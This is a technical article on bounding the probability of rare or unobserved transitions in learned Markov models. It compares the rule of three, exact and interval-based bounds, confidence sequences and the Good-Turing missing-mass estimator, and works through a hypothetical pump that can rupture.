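# Bounding the probability of unobserved and rare transitions in learned stochastic models

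## What a learned model does with transitions it has never seen

A stochastic model describes a system whose next step depends partly on chance, such as a pump that may clog. Engineers use these models to work out how likely a system is to fail. When they can't derive the probabilities from first principles, they estimate them from records of the system at work, but a rare step may be missing from those records. The usual estimate then gives that step a probability of zero, and engineers who rely on it may certify a system as safe when it will eventually fail badly. The best-known statistical methods for bounding what a sample has missed are the rule of three, for a single specified event, and the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything the sample does not contain.

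### Markov models and model checkers

The simplest of these models is the Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that this distribution depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. In state $s$, a controller picks an action $a$, and the successor $s'$ is then drawn with probability $P(s,a,s')$. Each state-action pair $(s,a)$ has its own distribution over successors. A transition is one possible step from $s$ under $a$ to $s'$. The successors with probability above zero form the support of the pair. In a graph of the model, the support determines which arrows leave a state, and the probabilities label those arrows. A policy (also called a "strategy" or "scheduler" in verification papers) fixes the choice of actions, which turns an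 MDP back into a Markov chain.

A probabilistic model checker computes the probability that a stochastic model satisfies a given property. In safety work, this is often a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states, such as failure states. The horizon is the number of steps considered, which may be infinite. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probability can depend on the scheduler, the rule for choosing actions. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) therefore defines the analysis of an MDP as computing the lowest and highest probabilities over all schedulers. For failure states, the highest probability is the worst case.

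Most current tools compute it by value iteration, which Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, set out as follows. Give the target states (here, the failure states) the value 1 and all other states the value 0. Then update every other state, again and again, by the rule

$$L_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, L_i(s').$$

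After $i$ rounds, $L_i(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching a failure state from $s$ within $i$ steps, and it increases towards the infinite-horizon value as $i$ grows. A transition with probability 0 in the model adds nothing to the sum, however likely failure is from the state it leads to.

### Learning the probabilities by counting

The probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ have to come from somewhere, and the plain method is to count. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, write $n(s,a)$ for the number of times the system took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ for the number of those times that led to $s'$. The estimate is the relative frequency

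$$\hat P(s,a,s') = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

In a worked example by Mao and colleagues, one input in the starting state led to state B 15 times and to state C 7 times, so the learned probabilities are 15/22 and 7/22, or about 0.68 and 0.32. (Their full algorithm also has to discover the states, which it does by merging observed histories whose continuations look statistically alike. It turns counts into probabilities in the same way at the end.)

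Relative frequencies are the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that no other distribution makes the observed data more probable. They therefore assign zero probability to any successor that never occurred in the sample. Probabilities sum to one, so giving an unseen successor a positive probability would lower the total for the observed successors and make the observed data less probable. Analysts can avoid the zeros by smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count, but they first need a list of the possible successors.

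### A pump with a hidden rupture

An imaginary pump has one state of interest, "running", and one action, to keep pumping. An engineer logs 1,000 steps from that state. The flow was normal in 900 of them and low in 80, and a sensor restarted in the remaining 20. Each of these steps includes both the outcome and the pump's return to "running". The pump also has a fourth possible outcome, which does not appear in the log. The casing ruptures with probability 0.0001 per step, and the pump cannot return to "running" afterward.

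Counting gives a model with normal flow at 0.90, low flow at 0.08, sensor restart at 0.02 and rupture at 0. To see how ordinary this outcome is, let $p$ be the true probability of rupture. One step avoids the rupture with probability $1-p$. If the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply, and a sample of $n$ steps misses the rupture altogether with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the probability that the log contains no rupture is 0.905. This probability falls slowly as the log gets longer.

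| Steps in the log | Chance that the log contains no rupture |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

The same formula shows that the log is only very weak evidence for a rupture probability of zero. If the rupture is given its true probability of 0.0001 and the other three probabilities are scaled down to make room, the 1,000 observations are still 90.5% as probable as they were under the learned model. Maximum likelihood selects the model without a rupture because of this small difference.

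Now suppose the pump has to work for 10,000 steps, ten times as long as the test. With the true probabilities, value iteration starts from $L_0 = 0$ for "running" and applies $L_{i+1} = p + (1-p)L_i$. This gives a rupture probability of $L_i = 1-(1-p)^i$ within $i$ steps, which is 63% for 10,000 steps. With the learned probabilities, $p$ is 0, so the value stays at 0 and the checker, whose arithmetic is correct in both cases, returns a rupture probability of 0 for any number of steps.

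### Independence and confidence

The formula for the miss probability treats repeated visits to one state-action pair as independent draws. The Markov property justifies this because the distribution over successors depends only on the current pair. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, can therefore split each recorded run into separate experiments, group them by pair, and count the outcomes in each group. If the real pump wears out, or if the state "running" covers both a cold pump and a hot one, the independence assumption fails and the formula no longer holds.

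Even in a true Markov process, the number of visits to a pair can depend on the outcomes of earlier visits. For example, a pump that has ruptured supplies no further samples. *Variance Reduction Methods for Sublinear Reinforcement Learning* (2018) handles this dependence with a result of Strehl and Littman. For any fixed sequence of $m$ outcomes, the probability that a run visits the pair $m$ times and produces exactly that sequence is at most the probability of the same sequence under $m$ independent draws. Any upper bound on the probability of a misleading sample under independent draws therefore also holds for samples taken from real runs.

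Any bound on the rupture probability $p$ computed from such a log can be wrong, because the log may be unrepresentative by chance. Analysts conventionally choose an error probability δ in advance, often 0.05, and use a method that gives a false bound with probability at most δ, whatever the true value of $p$. The bound is then said to hold "with confidence 1 − δ". This probability refers to the random sampling of the log, since $p$ is fixed and the bound computed from a completed log is either true or false.

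*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) illustrates the idea with a die that may be loaded. In five throws, one face never comes up. With δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality (a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value) puts the probability of that face between 0 and 0.55. The interval is wide because five throws provide very little information, but it includes probabilities above 0, whereas the relative frequency estimates the probability as exactly 0.

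### Why a zero differs from a small error

An event too rare to appear in a long test can still matter, because in safety work severe failures tend to be rare. Frequent serious failures show up early, and engineers remove them or abandon the design, so the serious failures that remain in operation are mostly rare. Designers also use several safeguards to prevent the worst outcomes. If the pump is destroyed only when two independent safeguards both fail, and each fails once in a hundred demands, the pump is destroyed once in ten thousand demands.

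An ordinary error in the probability of a transition that the model contains is usually tolerable. If the engineer had estimated the rupture probability at 0.00012 instead of 0.0001, the checker would have returned 70% over 10,000 steps instead of 63%. Either figure would have been too high to approve the pump. Small errors can do more damage when they are large relative to the probabilities themselves. For example, if the system leaves a state either for a safe shutdown or for a rupture, with probability 0.0001 each, it ends in rupture half the time. Estimates of 0.00015 for shutdown and 0.00005 for rupture are each off by only 0.00005, but they reduce the predicted chance of ending in rupture to a quarter. The model still contains the rupture, though, and more data will bring its estimated probability closer to the true value.

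Giving a transition a probability of zero removes it from the graph, and over an infinite horizon the consequences no longer shrink with the size of the error. The real pump eventually ruptures with probability 1, whether $p$ is one in ten thousand or one in a billion, but in the learned model it ruptures with probability 0. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proved a general result for a wide class of stochastic games that includes Markov chains and MDPs. If two models have the same supports, the difference between their values goes to 0 as the difference between their transition probabilities goes to 0. Without the condition on supports, this fails even for Markov chains. Chatterjee gives a family of them whose transition probabilities come arbitrarily close together while their values still differ by 1, the largest possible difference.

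Chatterjee considers the condition realistic in many cases, arguing that engineers typically know which variables a step can change and lack only the probabilities. This is plausible for a digital circuit, but much less so for a pump whose designers did not anticipate the rupture.

An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the system can stay forever and move from any state to any other. Meggendorfer and colleagues save samples by using the fact that the exact transition probabilities inside an end component don't affect the highest reachability probability. Only the support matters, meaning which outcomes have positive probability. In the learned model, "running" and its three recorded outcomes form an end component, so the checker would still return 0 if 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 were replaced by any other positive numbers with the same sum. If the rupture were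 added at any positive probability, they would no longer form an end component.

Over a finite horizon, the error from leaving out a transition does depend on its probability $p$. A model that omits the rupture overestimates the pump's chance of surviving by about one percentage point over 100 steps and by 63 points over 10,000. A missing transition therefore does little harm as long as $p$ times the number of steps is small, but checking this requires a bound on $p$.

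The size of a learned model's error also depends on how it is measured. If the three recorded frequencies were otherwise right, the absolute errors in the pump's distribution would add up to only 0.0002. Another common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between true and estimated probability. *On Learning Markov Chains* (Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, 2018) notes that this divergence is infinite whenever a possible outcome has an estimate of zero. The paper also distinguishes predicting the next step of a run from estimating the whole table of transition probabilities. States that a run seldom visits do little harm to prediction because they seldom come up, but they count as much as any other state in the table. If transition probabilities may be arbitrarily small, the table's worst-case error does not fall as the run gets longer. Verification uses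 the whole table, so a learned model can predict the pump's ordinary behaviour very well and still be useless for deciding whether the pump is safe.

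## Bounding one named transition that was never observed

A log of 1,000 steps without a rupture limits how large the pump's rupture probability $p$ can plausibly be, because a large $p$ would make such a log very unlikely. The limit is easy to calculate if the engineer chooses one transition before looking at the log.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

The probability that $n$ steps contain no rupture, $(1-p)^n$, falls as $p$ rises. The engineer picks an error probability δ and solves $(1-p)^n = \delta$ for $p$. The solution is

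$$u_n = 1-\delta^{1/n},$$

and if the log turns out clean, the engineer states that $p \le u_n$. This statement is false only if $p$ is above $u_n$. In that case a clean log has probability $(1-p)^n$, which is less than δ, so the engineer makes a false statement with probability less than δ whatever the true value of $p$. For the pump, with $n = 1{,}000$ and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.299%.

Taking logarithms gives a formula simple enough for mental arithmetic. The equation becomes $n \ln(1-p) = \ln\delta$, and for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

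$$u_n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.996. Rounding it to 3 gives the rule of three: if an event did not occur in $n$ independent trials, its probability is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The numerator rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. The number of trials needed for a given bound therefore grows fairly slowly as δ shrinks, whereas halving the bound takes twice as many trials.

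Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to a 1981 paper by Louis and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Doctors often face the problem of zero observed events with new treatments. If 1,500 people take a drug and nobody has a serious reaction, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 500 on the reaction rate.

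Winkler and his co-authors call the rule very accurate for large $n$. For small $n$, it is too high compared with the exact bound.

| Trials without the event | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The approximation is always conservative, because $-\ln(1-p)$ is larger than $p$ and 3 is larger than 2.996. The error hardly matters from about 30 trials onward.

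The pump's bound of 0.3% is correct, but it is 30 times the actual rupture probability of 0.01%. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the engineer would need about 30,000 steps without a rupture, and the real pump rarely runs that long without one. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a road test of a self-driving car needs. The pump's bound also assumes that steps are independent, so a bound for a new pump does not apply to a worn one.

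### Other intervals at a count of zero

Verification tools need an interval for every transition in the model, observed or not, so they usually apply a general-purpose method to all of them. These methods give very different intervals when the count is zero.

The most familiar one fails completely. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give the textbook interval as

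$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the relative frequency and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0$ the square root is 0 as well. The interval shrinks to the single point 0, which is the mistake it should have prevented.

Meggendorfer and colleagues surveyed the alternatives and recommended choosing a method whose error probability stays within δ for every value of $p$. Several popular intervals achieve this only on average over $p$, or only in large samples. The survey compares three methods that meet the requirement: Hoeffding's inequality, the Clopper-Pearson interval, and the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction (an adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers).

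The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the reasoning behind the exact bound to any count. Its upper limit is the $p$ at which the observed count or a lower one would have probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the $p$ at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability. When the count is zero, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$, or 0.37% for the pump. This is higher than 0.30% because the interval reserves half of δ for the lower limit, even though a lower limit of 0 cannot be wrong.

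The engineer has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the count. Switching from the two-sided to the one-sided formula whenever the count is zero gives a tighter bound, but the intervals then have less than 95% coverage for some values of $p$. For example, suppose that $p$ is just above 0.299% and $n$ is 1,000. The log contains no events with a probability of almost 5%, and the one-sided bound is then below $p$. With a probability of another 1.2%, the log contains eight or more events, and the lower limit of the two-sided interval is then above $p$. The total error probability is about 6.2%. The online calculator described in StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* switched formulas in this way from June 2004 until August 2007, when the change was reversed because of the lost coverage. For a failure transition, only the upper limit matters,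 so a one-sided interval is the natural choice.

An analyst who needs both limits can avoid some of the conservatism of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which combines two one-sided tests, each at half the error probability. In *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, Agresti and Min (2001) found that building the interval from a single two-sided test is less conservative.

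Hoeffding's inequality wastes far more. Its one-sided upper limit is

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which gives 3.9% for the pump, 13 times the exact bound. If $p$ really were 3.9%, a clean log of 1,000 steps would have a probability below $10^{-17}$, yet the inequality does not exclude it.

The relative frequency of an event with probability $p$ typically strays from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This spread is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because it allows for that much spread at every $p$. Near zero the real spread is only about $\sqrt{p/n}$. A frequency of 0 is $p$ below the true value, which is $\sqrt{np}$ times the typical spread, so a clean log becomes implausible once $np$ exceeds a few. The resulting bound shrinks like $1/n$, whereas Hoeffding's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. To get Hoeffding's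 limit down to 0.30%, the engineer would need about 167,000 clean steps.

Another common method, the empirical Bernstein interval, replaces the worst-case spread with one estimated from the sample. If the transition never appears in the log, the estimated spread is 0, leaving only a correction term that shrinks like $1/n$ but has a large constant.

| Method (δ = 0.05, no ruptures in 1,000 steps) | Upper limit on $p$ |
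|---|---|
| Exact zero-count bound, one-sided | 0.30% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 0.37% |
| Wilson with continuity correction, two-sided | 0.48% |
| Empirical Bernstein, two-sided | 0.96% |
| Scenario-based interval, two-sided | 1.05% |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 3.9% |
| Hoeffding, two-sided | 4.3% |

Badings and colleagues derived the scenario-based interval from results about optimisation under randomly sampled constraints, in work on controlling systems with irregular noise. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that it is a weaker version of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. The equations that define the two intervals are identical except that the scenario-based ones have δ/(2n) in place of δ/2. The scenario-based interval is therefore the Clopper-Pearson interval for an error probability of δ/n. It always contains the Clopper-Pearson interval for δ, and the two coincide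 only for a single sample. At a count of zero, its upper limit is $1-(\delta/2n)^{1/n}$, which for the pump is nearly three times the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit.

In Meggendorfer and colleagues' tests on standard verification benchmarks, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with either the corrected Wilson interval or Clopper-Pearson cut the required number of samples by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.44. The gain is smaller than in the table because the comparison assumes the worst case for each transition, a relative frequency of 1/2, where Hoeffding's inequality is at its best. They found that the corrected Wilson interval is narrower near 1/2 and Clopper-Pearson is narrower near 0 and 1, which makes Clopper-Pearson the better choice of the two for rare failures. In their die example, Clopper-Pearson lowers the upper limit for the missing face from 0.55 to 0.45.

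### The Bayesian counterpart

A Bayesian analyst treats $p$ as uncertain and describes the uncertainty by a probability distribution, called the prior before the data arrive and the posterior afterwards. The uniform prior gives every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 the same density. A clean log has probability $(1-p)^n$, so the posterior density is proportional to this, and scaling it to a total of 1 gives $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The posterior probability that $p$ exceeds some value $u$ is then $(1-u)^{n+1}$. Setting this equal to δ gives the upper limit

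$$1-\delta^{1/(n+1)}.$$

This equals the exact zero-count bound with one more trial in which the transition did not occur. For the pump, the two bounds are nearly equal, at 0.002988 and 0.002991.

However, the Bayesian limit is a statement about $p$ given this particular log and the chosen prior, whereas the zero-count bound limits how often the method errs, whatever $p$ is. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for the transitions of an arbitrary system.

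Other priors have as strong a claim to neutrality as the uniform prior. One is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives the pump a 95% limit of about 0.19%. Winkler and his co-authors warn that such priors can give conflicting results when the count is zero, and they recommend priors that express real knowledge about the event, which a later section covers.

They also warn against using a cautious upper limit as though it were an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar point about medical comparisons, where the rule of three has no equally simple counterpart for positive counts and decision makers may mix methods. Suppose a rival pump ruptured once in 1,000 steps. An engineer who uses the rule of three for the clean pump and the relative frequency for its rival gets 0.3% and 0.1%, and would choose the pump that ruptured because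 its figure is lower. Using the same method for both pumps ranks the clean pump as safer. The exact one-sided limits are 0.30% for the clean pump and 0.47% for its rival, and the posterior means of $p$ under the uniform prior are 0.1% and 0.2%.

### Several named transitions at once

An engineer usually needs to bound more than one transition. If the transitions all belong to the same state-action pair, the engineer can treat them as a single event. Suppose the engineer listed rupture, motor fire and shaft failure as possible outcomes before the test, and none of them occurred in 1,000 steps. The event "one of these three" then has a count of zero, so the total probability of the three is at most 0.30%. The list can be any length, but the engineer has to write it before seeing the data. This argument doesn't apply to a list of everything missing from the log, made after looking at it. Bounding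 the probability of "anything I did not see" needs the different methods of the next section.

For transitions from different pairs, the standard approach is to divide δ among them. If each of $m$ bounds has error probability δ/m, the probability that at least one of them is false is at most the sum, δ. (This is the union bound.) With $n$ samples of each pair, every zero-count bound rises to

$$1-\left(\frac{\delta}{m}\right)^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{n}.$$

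The bound grows only with the logarithm of $m$. With 1,000 samples per pair, the bound is 0.53% for ten transitions, 0.76% for a hundred and 1.7% for a million. The number $m$ has to include every transition for which the engineer would have quoted a bound, not just those whose count turned out to be zero.

Meggendorfer and colleagues looked for ways to use δ more efficiently. Because different pairs produce independent samples, each of $m$ pairs can receive $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$ instead of δ/m. For ten pairs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0051 instead of 0.0050, and it saved about 1% of the samples in their benchmarks. Knowing the graph saves slightly more. A pair with one possible successor needs no estimate, and a pair with two needs only one, since the probabilities sum to 1.

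Multiplying bounds has the opposite effect and makes the result too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that when analysts combine several rule-of-three probabilities, the pessimism builds up beyond the intended 5% level. Take two independent safeguards, each of which has passed 1,000 tests without failing. Multiplying the two bounds puts the probability that both fail at no more than 8.9 in a million. If this is false, the true failure probabilities satisfy $p_1p_2 > u_n^2$, and the chance that both tests came out clean is

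$$(1-p_1)^n(1-p_2)^n \le \left(1-\sqrt{p_1p_2}\right)^{2n} < (1-u_n)^{2n} = \delta^2.$$

The error probability is therefore below 0.25% rather than 5%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in only the product can use $1-\delta^{1/(2n)}$ for each safeguard, which lowers the joint bound to 2.2 in a million.

### Looking at the log more than once

The calculations so far assume that the engineer fixed $n$ in advance. In practice, people check a log as it grows and stop when the result looks good enough. Many verification algorithms similarly draw samples, compute an interval for each transition, solve the resulting model, and repeat until the answer is precise enough.

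Kueffner and colleagues show that recomputing a fixed-sample interval after each round of sampling, and stopping once it looks precise, breaks the guarantee when each round reuses the full δ. The interval misses the true value with probability at most δ at any one sample size chosen beforehand. Checking many sample sizes creates more chances for an interval to miss, and stopping when one looks precise makes the choice of reported interval depend on the data.

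Their proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that over an endless series of trials, the gap between the relative frequency and the true probability $p$ exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ infinitely often, with probability 1. The usual fixed-sample intervals contain the relative frequency and have widths of order $1/\sqrt n$, so at $p = 1/2$, for every small enough δ, the probability that every interval in the series contains $p$ is 0.

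Kueffner and colleagues argue that this flaw invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier work on the problem, including that of Suilen and colleagues. They name one exception, an algorithm that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019, but even its implementation did not divide δ as the paper prescribed. The flaw may do little harm in practice. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which programs that use Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail, because the inequality leaves so much slack. A tighter interval leaves less slack, so an analyst who follows Meggendorfer and colleagues' advice to use one has more reason to worry about repeated looking.

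One remedy is to divide δ among the looks as well, giving the $i$-th look a share $\delta_i$ so that the shares add up to at most δ. Suppose the engineer checks the pump's log every 100 steps and makes the shares proportional to $1/i^2$. At the tenth look, after 1,000 clean steps, the zero-count bound is 0.81% instead of 0.30%. Halving the share at every look is worse, because the bound at look $i$ is then about $\ln(2^i/\delta)/(100i)$, which never falls below 0.69% however long the pump runs. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to the general-purpose intervals whenever the looks are evenly spaced and the shares shrink exponentially.

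Their preferred remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all true together with probability at least 1 − δ. An analyst can then stop at any time and for any reason. One of their constructions works like a series of bets. For each candidate value $q$ of the transition probability, the analyst makes a forecast before every step, using only earlier steps, and keeps the running product

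$$M_n(q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{probability of outcome } i \text{ under the forecast}}{\text{probability of outcome } i \text{ under } q}.$$

If $q$ is the true value, the product behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game, so its expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The analyst discards each $q$ whose product has passed 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval.

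With a uniform prior, the forecast probability that step $i$ is clean, after $i-1$ clean steps, is $i/(i+1)$. Over $n$ clean steps these probabilities multiply to $1/(n+1)$, so the upper limit is $1-(\delta/(n+1))^{1/n}$, or 0.99% for the pump.

In experiments on benchmark models with known supports, the best new method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method did best on each model. A corrected version of the 2019 algorithm needed 50 times as many. Much of that gap comes from using the intervals continuously to decide where to sample next.

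The pump's engineer does not need any of this while the log contains no event, because the one-sided zero-count bound keeps its confidence level however often the engineer checks it. The bound after $n$ steps with no event is false exactly when $(1-p)^n < \delta$. Let $n^*$ be the first $n$ for which this holds, so that every bound issued before step $n^*$ is true. A false bound can then occur only if the first $n^*$ steps contain no event, which has probability $(1-p)^{n^*} < \delta$.

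For the pump, $n^*$ is 29,956. The engineer can check the pump after every step and quote the current bound each time, and the probability of ever quoting a false bound is still below 5%. The law of the iterated logarithm is not a problem here because a count that stays at zero doesn't fluctuate. A quoted bound can be false only if the pump survives for at least $n^*$ steps.

A reader who implements Kueffner and colleagues' definitions literally would lose this bound. Their appendix sets the Clopper-Pearson interval to [0, 1] whenever the count is 0, so no number of clean steps would bound the probability of the rupture. Only the lower limit of the formula is undefined at zero, and Meggendorfer and colleagues follow the usual convention of replacing only that limit by 0. Kueffner and colleagues' definition also conflicts with their own proof that the interval narrows at the best possible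 rate, which uses the ordinary upper limit. If the interval were [0, 1] at every count of zero, its greatest width would be 1 for every sample size and the result would be false.

An engineer can recheck the zero-count bound without correcting for repeated looks only until the first rupture. To keep quoting bounds after that, the engineer can assign δ/2 to the zero-count bound and δ/2 to a confidence sequence that takes over once a rupture has occurred. This raises the pump's bound from 0.30% to 0.37% while the log shows no ruptures.

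Discarding the log after a rupture voids the guarantee entirely. If the engineer installs an identical pump after each rupture and restarts the count, a run of 1,000 clean steps will eventually occur for any $p$ below 1. The rule of three applied to that run alone will give a bound of 0.3%, even if the true probability is ten times higher.

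## Estimating the total probability of everything unseen

The zero-count bound applies to transitions that the engineer chose before looking at the log. A rupture that nobody anticipated would not be among them, so the engineer may also want to bound the probability of any outcome missing from the log. The rule of three does not justify a bound of 0.3% here, because the log determines which outcomes count as unseen, so none of its 1,000 steps could have led to one.

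### Events defined by the data

The rule of three does not bound the total probability of all unseen outcomes. A sample of 1,000 draws from a million equally likely outcomes contains at most 1,000 different outcomes, so it misses at least 999,000, which together have at least 99.9% of the probability. The rule of three would put their total at no more than 0.3%, because no draw fell outside the set of observed outcomes. But that is true of every sample from any distribution, so the zero count gives no information about the total probability of the unseen outcomes.

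The derivation of the rule assumes an event fixed before sampling. If a set of outcomes has probability 0.999, the chance that 1,000 draws all miss it is $0.001^{1000}$, or $10^{-3000}$. This holds for any set of 999,000 outcomes chosen in advance. But there are very many such sets, and every sample misses at least one of them. An analyst who bounds the probability of the unseen outcomes has chosen the set after seeing the sample, so the sample always misses it.

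Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, treats the problem as one of selective inference, the branch of statistics for quantities that analysts choose using the data. One of his examples is a report on cancer in New Zealand in 2006, in which Maori women under 30 had 58 new cases across 37 of the 75 types studied. To bound the probability of each of the other 38 types, an analyst could divide δ among all 75, as for any list of named transitions. This requires a complete list, but there are far more than 75 types of cancer.

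Painsky derives a bound on the probability of the most likely unseen outcome that does not depend on the number of possible outcomes. For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.78%. The rule of three, with δ divided among the listed outcomes, gives a higher bound when the list has more than about 130 entries. Without listing the possible outcomes, the pump's engineer can state with 95% confidence that no single outcome missing from the log has a probability above 0.78%.

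However, this bound applies to each unseen outcome separately, not to their total probability. In the example with a million outcomes, each unseen outcome has a probability of one in a million, far below 0.78%, but their total probability is at least 99.9%.

### The missing mass

The sum has a name of its own. Let $p_x$ be the probability of outcome $x$ for a given state-action pair, and let $N_x$ be the number of times $x$ occurs in $n$ samples of that pair. The missing mass is

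$$M_n = \sum_{x:\,N_x=0} p_x.$$

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an example with four possible outcomes, a, b, c and d. If three draws produce b, c and b, the missing mass $M_n$ is the probability of a plus the probability of d, which is also the probability that the next draw will be something new. Ecologists call the remainder, $1-M_n$, the sample coverage.

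The rupture probability is a fixed property of the pump, but the missing mass depends on the log as well. It is 0.0001 if the log contains no rupture and 0 if it contains one. An outcome $x$ adds $p_x$ to the missing mass when all $n$ draws miss it, which has probability $(1-p_x)^n$, so the expected value is

$$E[M_n] = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n.$$

For the pump this is about 0.009%, nearly all of it from the rupture.

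The engineer can't evaluate this formula, because it contains the unknown probabilities. Laplace's method, the oldest form of smoothing, adds one to the count of every possible outcome, so the estimate depends on how many outcomes the engineer assumes are possible. From the same log, the estimate of the pump's missing mass is 1/1,004, or 0.1%, if the engineer assumes one unseen outcome, and 1,000/2,003, or 50%, if the engineer assumes 1,000.

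### The Good-Turing estimator

While working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass without a list of possible outcomes. I. J. Good, his colleague at Bletchley Park, published it in 1953 in a paper about the frequencies of animal species.

Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, derives the estimator by leaving out one draw at a time. The analyst sets aside one of the $n$ draws and checks whether its outcome occurs among the other $n-1$. Because the draws are independent, the probability that it does not is the missing mass of the other $n-1$ draws. A single yes-or-no check is a very crude estimate of that probability, so the analyst repeats it for every draw and uses the proportion of draws whose outcome appears nowhere else in the sample as the estimate.

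A draw is a surprise exactly when its outcome occurs once in the whole sample, which makes it a singleton. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of singletons, the proportion of surprises is

$$\hat M = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good-Turing estimator.

Its average error is easy to work out. Outcome $x$ is a singleton with probability $np_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ draws can be the one that produces it and the others must all miss it. The expected value of the estimator is therefore $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, which is the expected missing mass of a sample with one draw fewer. Subtracting the expected missing mass of the full sample gives the bias:

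$$E[\hat M]-E[M_n] = \sum_x p_x^2(1-p_x)^{n-1} = \frac1n\sum_x p_x\cdot np_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}.$$

None of the terms is negative, so the bias is at least 0, and on average the estimator does not underestimate the unseen probability. In the last sum, the factor after the dot is the probability that $x$ is a singleton, which is at most 1. Since the $p_x$ add up to 1, the bias is at most $1/n$.

The limit of $1/n$ is larger than necessary. An outcome is most likely to occur exactly once when $p_x = 1/n$, and even then the probability is only about 0.37 in a large sample. For 1,000 draws, the bias is therefore at most 0.037 percentage points.

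Many analyses treat the sample size as a Poisson random variable, which simplifies the mathematics by making the counts of different outcomes independent. The bias disappears in that model, but *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) points out that it remains when the sample size is fixed.

### What singletons reveal

Suppose a second pump's controller records a detailed fault code at each step. In 1,000 steps, 12 codes occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next step produces a code not in the log is then 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

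The estimate is plausible because a log rarely contains so many singletons unless many rare outcomes are possible. The faults seen once are therefore evidence of similar faults not yet seen. If the pump had 120 possible faults with a probability of 0.0001 each, the log would contain about 11 of them on average, nearly all only once, and about 109 would remain unseen. The expected number of singletons would be 10.9 and the expected missing mass 1.09%.

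Rare outcomes that do occur look more common than they are. According to Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, the relative frequency of an outcome, averaged over the samples that contain it, is

$$\frac{p_x}{1-(1-p_x)^n}.$$

For an outcome with the rupture's probability of 0.0001 and a log of 1,000 steps, this is about 0.105%, roughly ten times the true probability. Good's method also corrects this overestimate. It estimates the total probability of all outcomes seen $k$ times as $(k+1)\Phi_{k+1}/n$, where $\Phi_{k+1}$ is the number of outcomes seen $k+1$ times. If three of the fault codes occurred twice, the 12 singletons get a total probability of 0.6%, half their combined relative frequency. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) proposes a rival method for estimating the probability of every outcome, and argues that Good's method helps mostly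 with rare items.

Every outcome in the first pump's log occurred at least 20 times, so the log has no singletons and the estimate of the missing mass is 0, even though the pump can rupture. This is consistent with a bias close to zero because bias is the average error over many repetitions of the whole test, where the engineer installs an identical pump after each rupture.

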